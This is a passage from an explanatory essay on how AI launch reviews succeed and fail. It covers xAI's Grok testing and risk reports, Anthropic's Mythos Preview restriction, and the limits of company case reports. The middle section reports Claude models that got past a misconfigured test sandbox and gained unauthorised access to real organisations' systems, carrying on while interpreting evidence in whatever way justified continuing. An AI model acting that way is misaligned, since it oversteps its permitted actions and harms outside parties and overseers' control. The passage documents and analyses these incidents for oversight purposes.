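xAI had published the Grok 4.1 card only a month before the button appeared. It covers a chat model and has no tests of image generation or editing. The company mentions a filter that blocks requests for child sexual abuse material, but gives error rates only for its filters on biology and chemistry. Even those results should have made a careful reader cautious. The biology filter missed 3% of direct requests and 20% of those that came with text designed to get around it.

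The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that, according to two people, safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. If their accounts are accurate, these warnings named the harm that later occurred, whereas OpenAI's testers had only felt that something was off. In that case, better testing would not have helped, because the managers had already decided to ignore the results.

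X also had legal duties to assess the risk. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report on the risks of their services, and the European Commission is investigating whether X prepared and submitted a separate assessment before it deployed Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports from her forthcoming study that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item", on the grounds that X had it under control.

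X might argue that Grok is a separate service that its reports did not need to cover. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between the two and concluded that every variant of Grok is either part of X or closely enough related to be included. Whichever view is legally correct, neither xAI's card for the chat model nor X's reports on the social network covered the button that connected them.

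British law also requires a platform to update its risk assessment before making a significant change, as Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, explained when it opened an investigation in January. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission has yet announced whether X did so, and X may have done an assessment that outsiders haven't seen.

xAI made only limited changes to its text tests after these failures. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, the company again measured refusals with the test set from the Grok 4 card. That helps readers compare versions, but the set consists of single requests. It can't show how Grok responds to a thread of hateful posts, which is what went wrong in July 2025.

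### When the test caused the harm

In the summer of 2026, AI developers discovered that the tests themselves could do damage. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer assessment.

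Anthropic runs security exercises before release to find out how dangerous a model's abilities are. An outside firm built the exercises that went wrong. The models were told the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access to the real internet. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that protect its released products.

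Research on evaluation awareness mostly concerns models that recognise a test and behave better than usual. Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite error when it treated the real internet as a simulation and took actions that affected outside systems. An honest mistake does not fully explain this, because when Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 did recognise that its target was a real company, but assumed without checking that the exercise allowed the attack. Anthropic concluded that the models had caused these incidents by pursuing the task recklessly and interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

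Anthropic's pre-release audits had not shown how serious the problem was. The company had seen milder forms and described them in system cards, but it had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When researchers built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. The first search for incidents had covered roughly 141,000 records and found six harmful runs. The behaviour was very rare across Anthropic's tests as a whole but common in one situation, so running more of the old tests would have been a poor way to find it.

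Two newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of attempts at the new exercise. Before doing so, they always stated that the setting was simulated, which was true this time. Anthropic is unsure how worrying the result is.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and the safeguards are on. It also believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It has set conditions that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. Isolation can't solve the whole problem, because some tests need an internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

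### Claude Mythos Preview

Earlier that year, an assessment led Anthropic to withhold a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The model's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, explains how the company reached the decision.

Early in training, Anthropic staff saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. They worried that it might damage the company's systems, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting employees use it widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. A day is a short time for such a review. Anthropic acknowledges that it found some problems in its safety processes only after staff started using the model.

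Further tests then changed the release plan by showing that Mythos Preview could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability can help defenders repair software or criminals break into it. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to a few partners that maintain important software, and restricted them to security work.

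This evidence was much easier to act on than the unease of OpenAI's testers. A tester who has watched a model break into a web browser has proved that it can, and good benchmark scores or user ratings don't change that. Reviewers who suspect that a model is subtly worse for people's mental health rarely have such definite evidence to show a manager. Launch reviews may therefore be better at stopping dangerous abilities than subtly harmful behaviour.

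Anthropic says in a footnote to the card that its safety framework did not require the restriction. Its formal assessment found that catastrophic risks remained low, yet the company judged that Mythos Preview was not ready for everyone. This is encouraging evidence that the company's managers will respond to a danger their policy does not cover. But they could have released the model to everyone without breaking the policy, and different managers, or the same ones with a competitor close behind, might have done so.

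The restriction changed how people eventually got access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed its Claude Fable models to offer abilities at this level more widely. Most customers now get Fable, with safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The April card doesn't show how much harm the delay prevented. That would be hard to find out, because nobody can observe the attacks a general release would have made possible.

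Anthropic also had unusual reasons to publicise this decision, since it wanted partners for its security programme and stood to gain a reputation for caution and technical skill. A company that drops a disappointing or dangerous product usually has no such reason to write about it. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general release.

### What case reports leave out

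The public learns about most failed launches but very few prevented ones, so a collection of public failures can show how reviews fail but not how often. Suppose one company prepares 22 harmful launches and its reviewers stop 20, while another company prepares two and its reviewers stop neither. Both companies have two public failures, although the first company's reviewers caught 91% of its harmful launches and the second company's caught none.

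Companies sometimes publish smaller successes. Microsoft, for example, reported that it tightened the filters on MAI-Image-1 after finding that the model added children to pictures. Companies choose which cases to publish, so the flattering ones are probably overrepresented.

The company involved also often writes the only detailed account of a failure. OpenAI's report on GPT-4o is fairly credible because it includes facts that embarrass the company, above all that managers overruled testers who had doubts. But it omits test scores and the number of people in the trial, so outsiders can't judge how strong the favourable evidence was.

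A first explanation may also be wrong without anyone intending to mislead. In July 2026, Anthropic described the security incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, after a more thorough analysis of the records, it had concluded that the models' own behaviour was at fault. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote. It also found the fourth incident only because, while assembling records for METR, the testing organisation, it noticed some that its first search had missed.

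Outside investigators can correct some of this. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to its records and to let employees share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks. That access depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas Ofcom can demand information by law and fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. As a side effect of its inquiry into X, Ofcom found that some accounts without age checks could still see pornography in certain circumstances, and X fixed the fault (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). But in October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still gathering evidence on whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal images.
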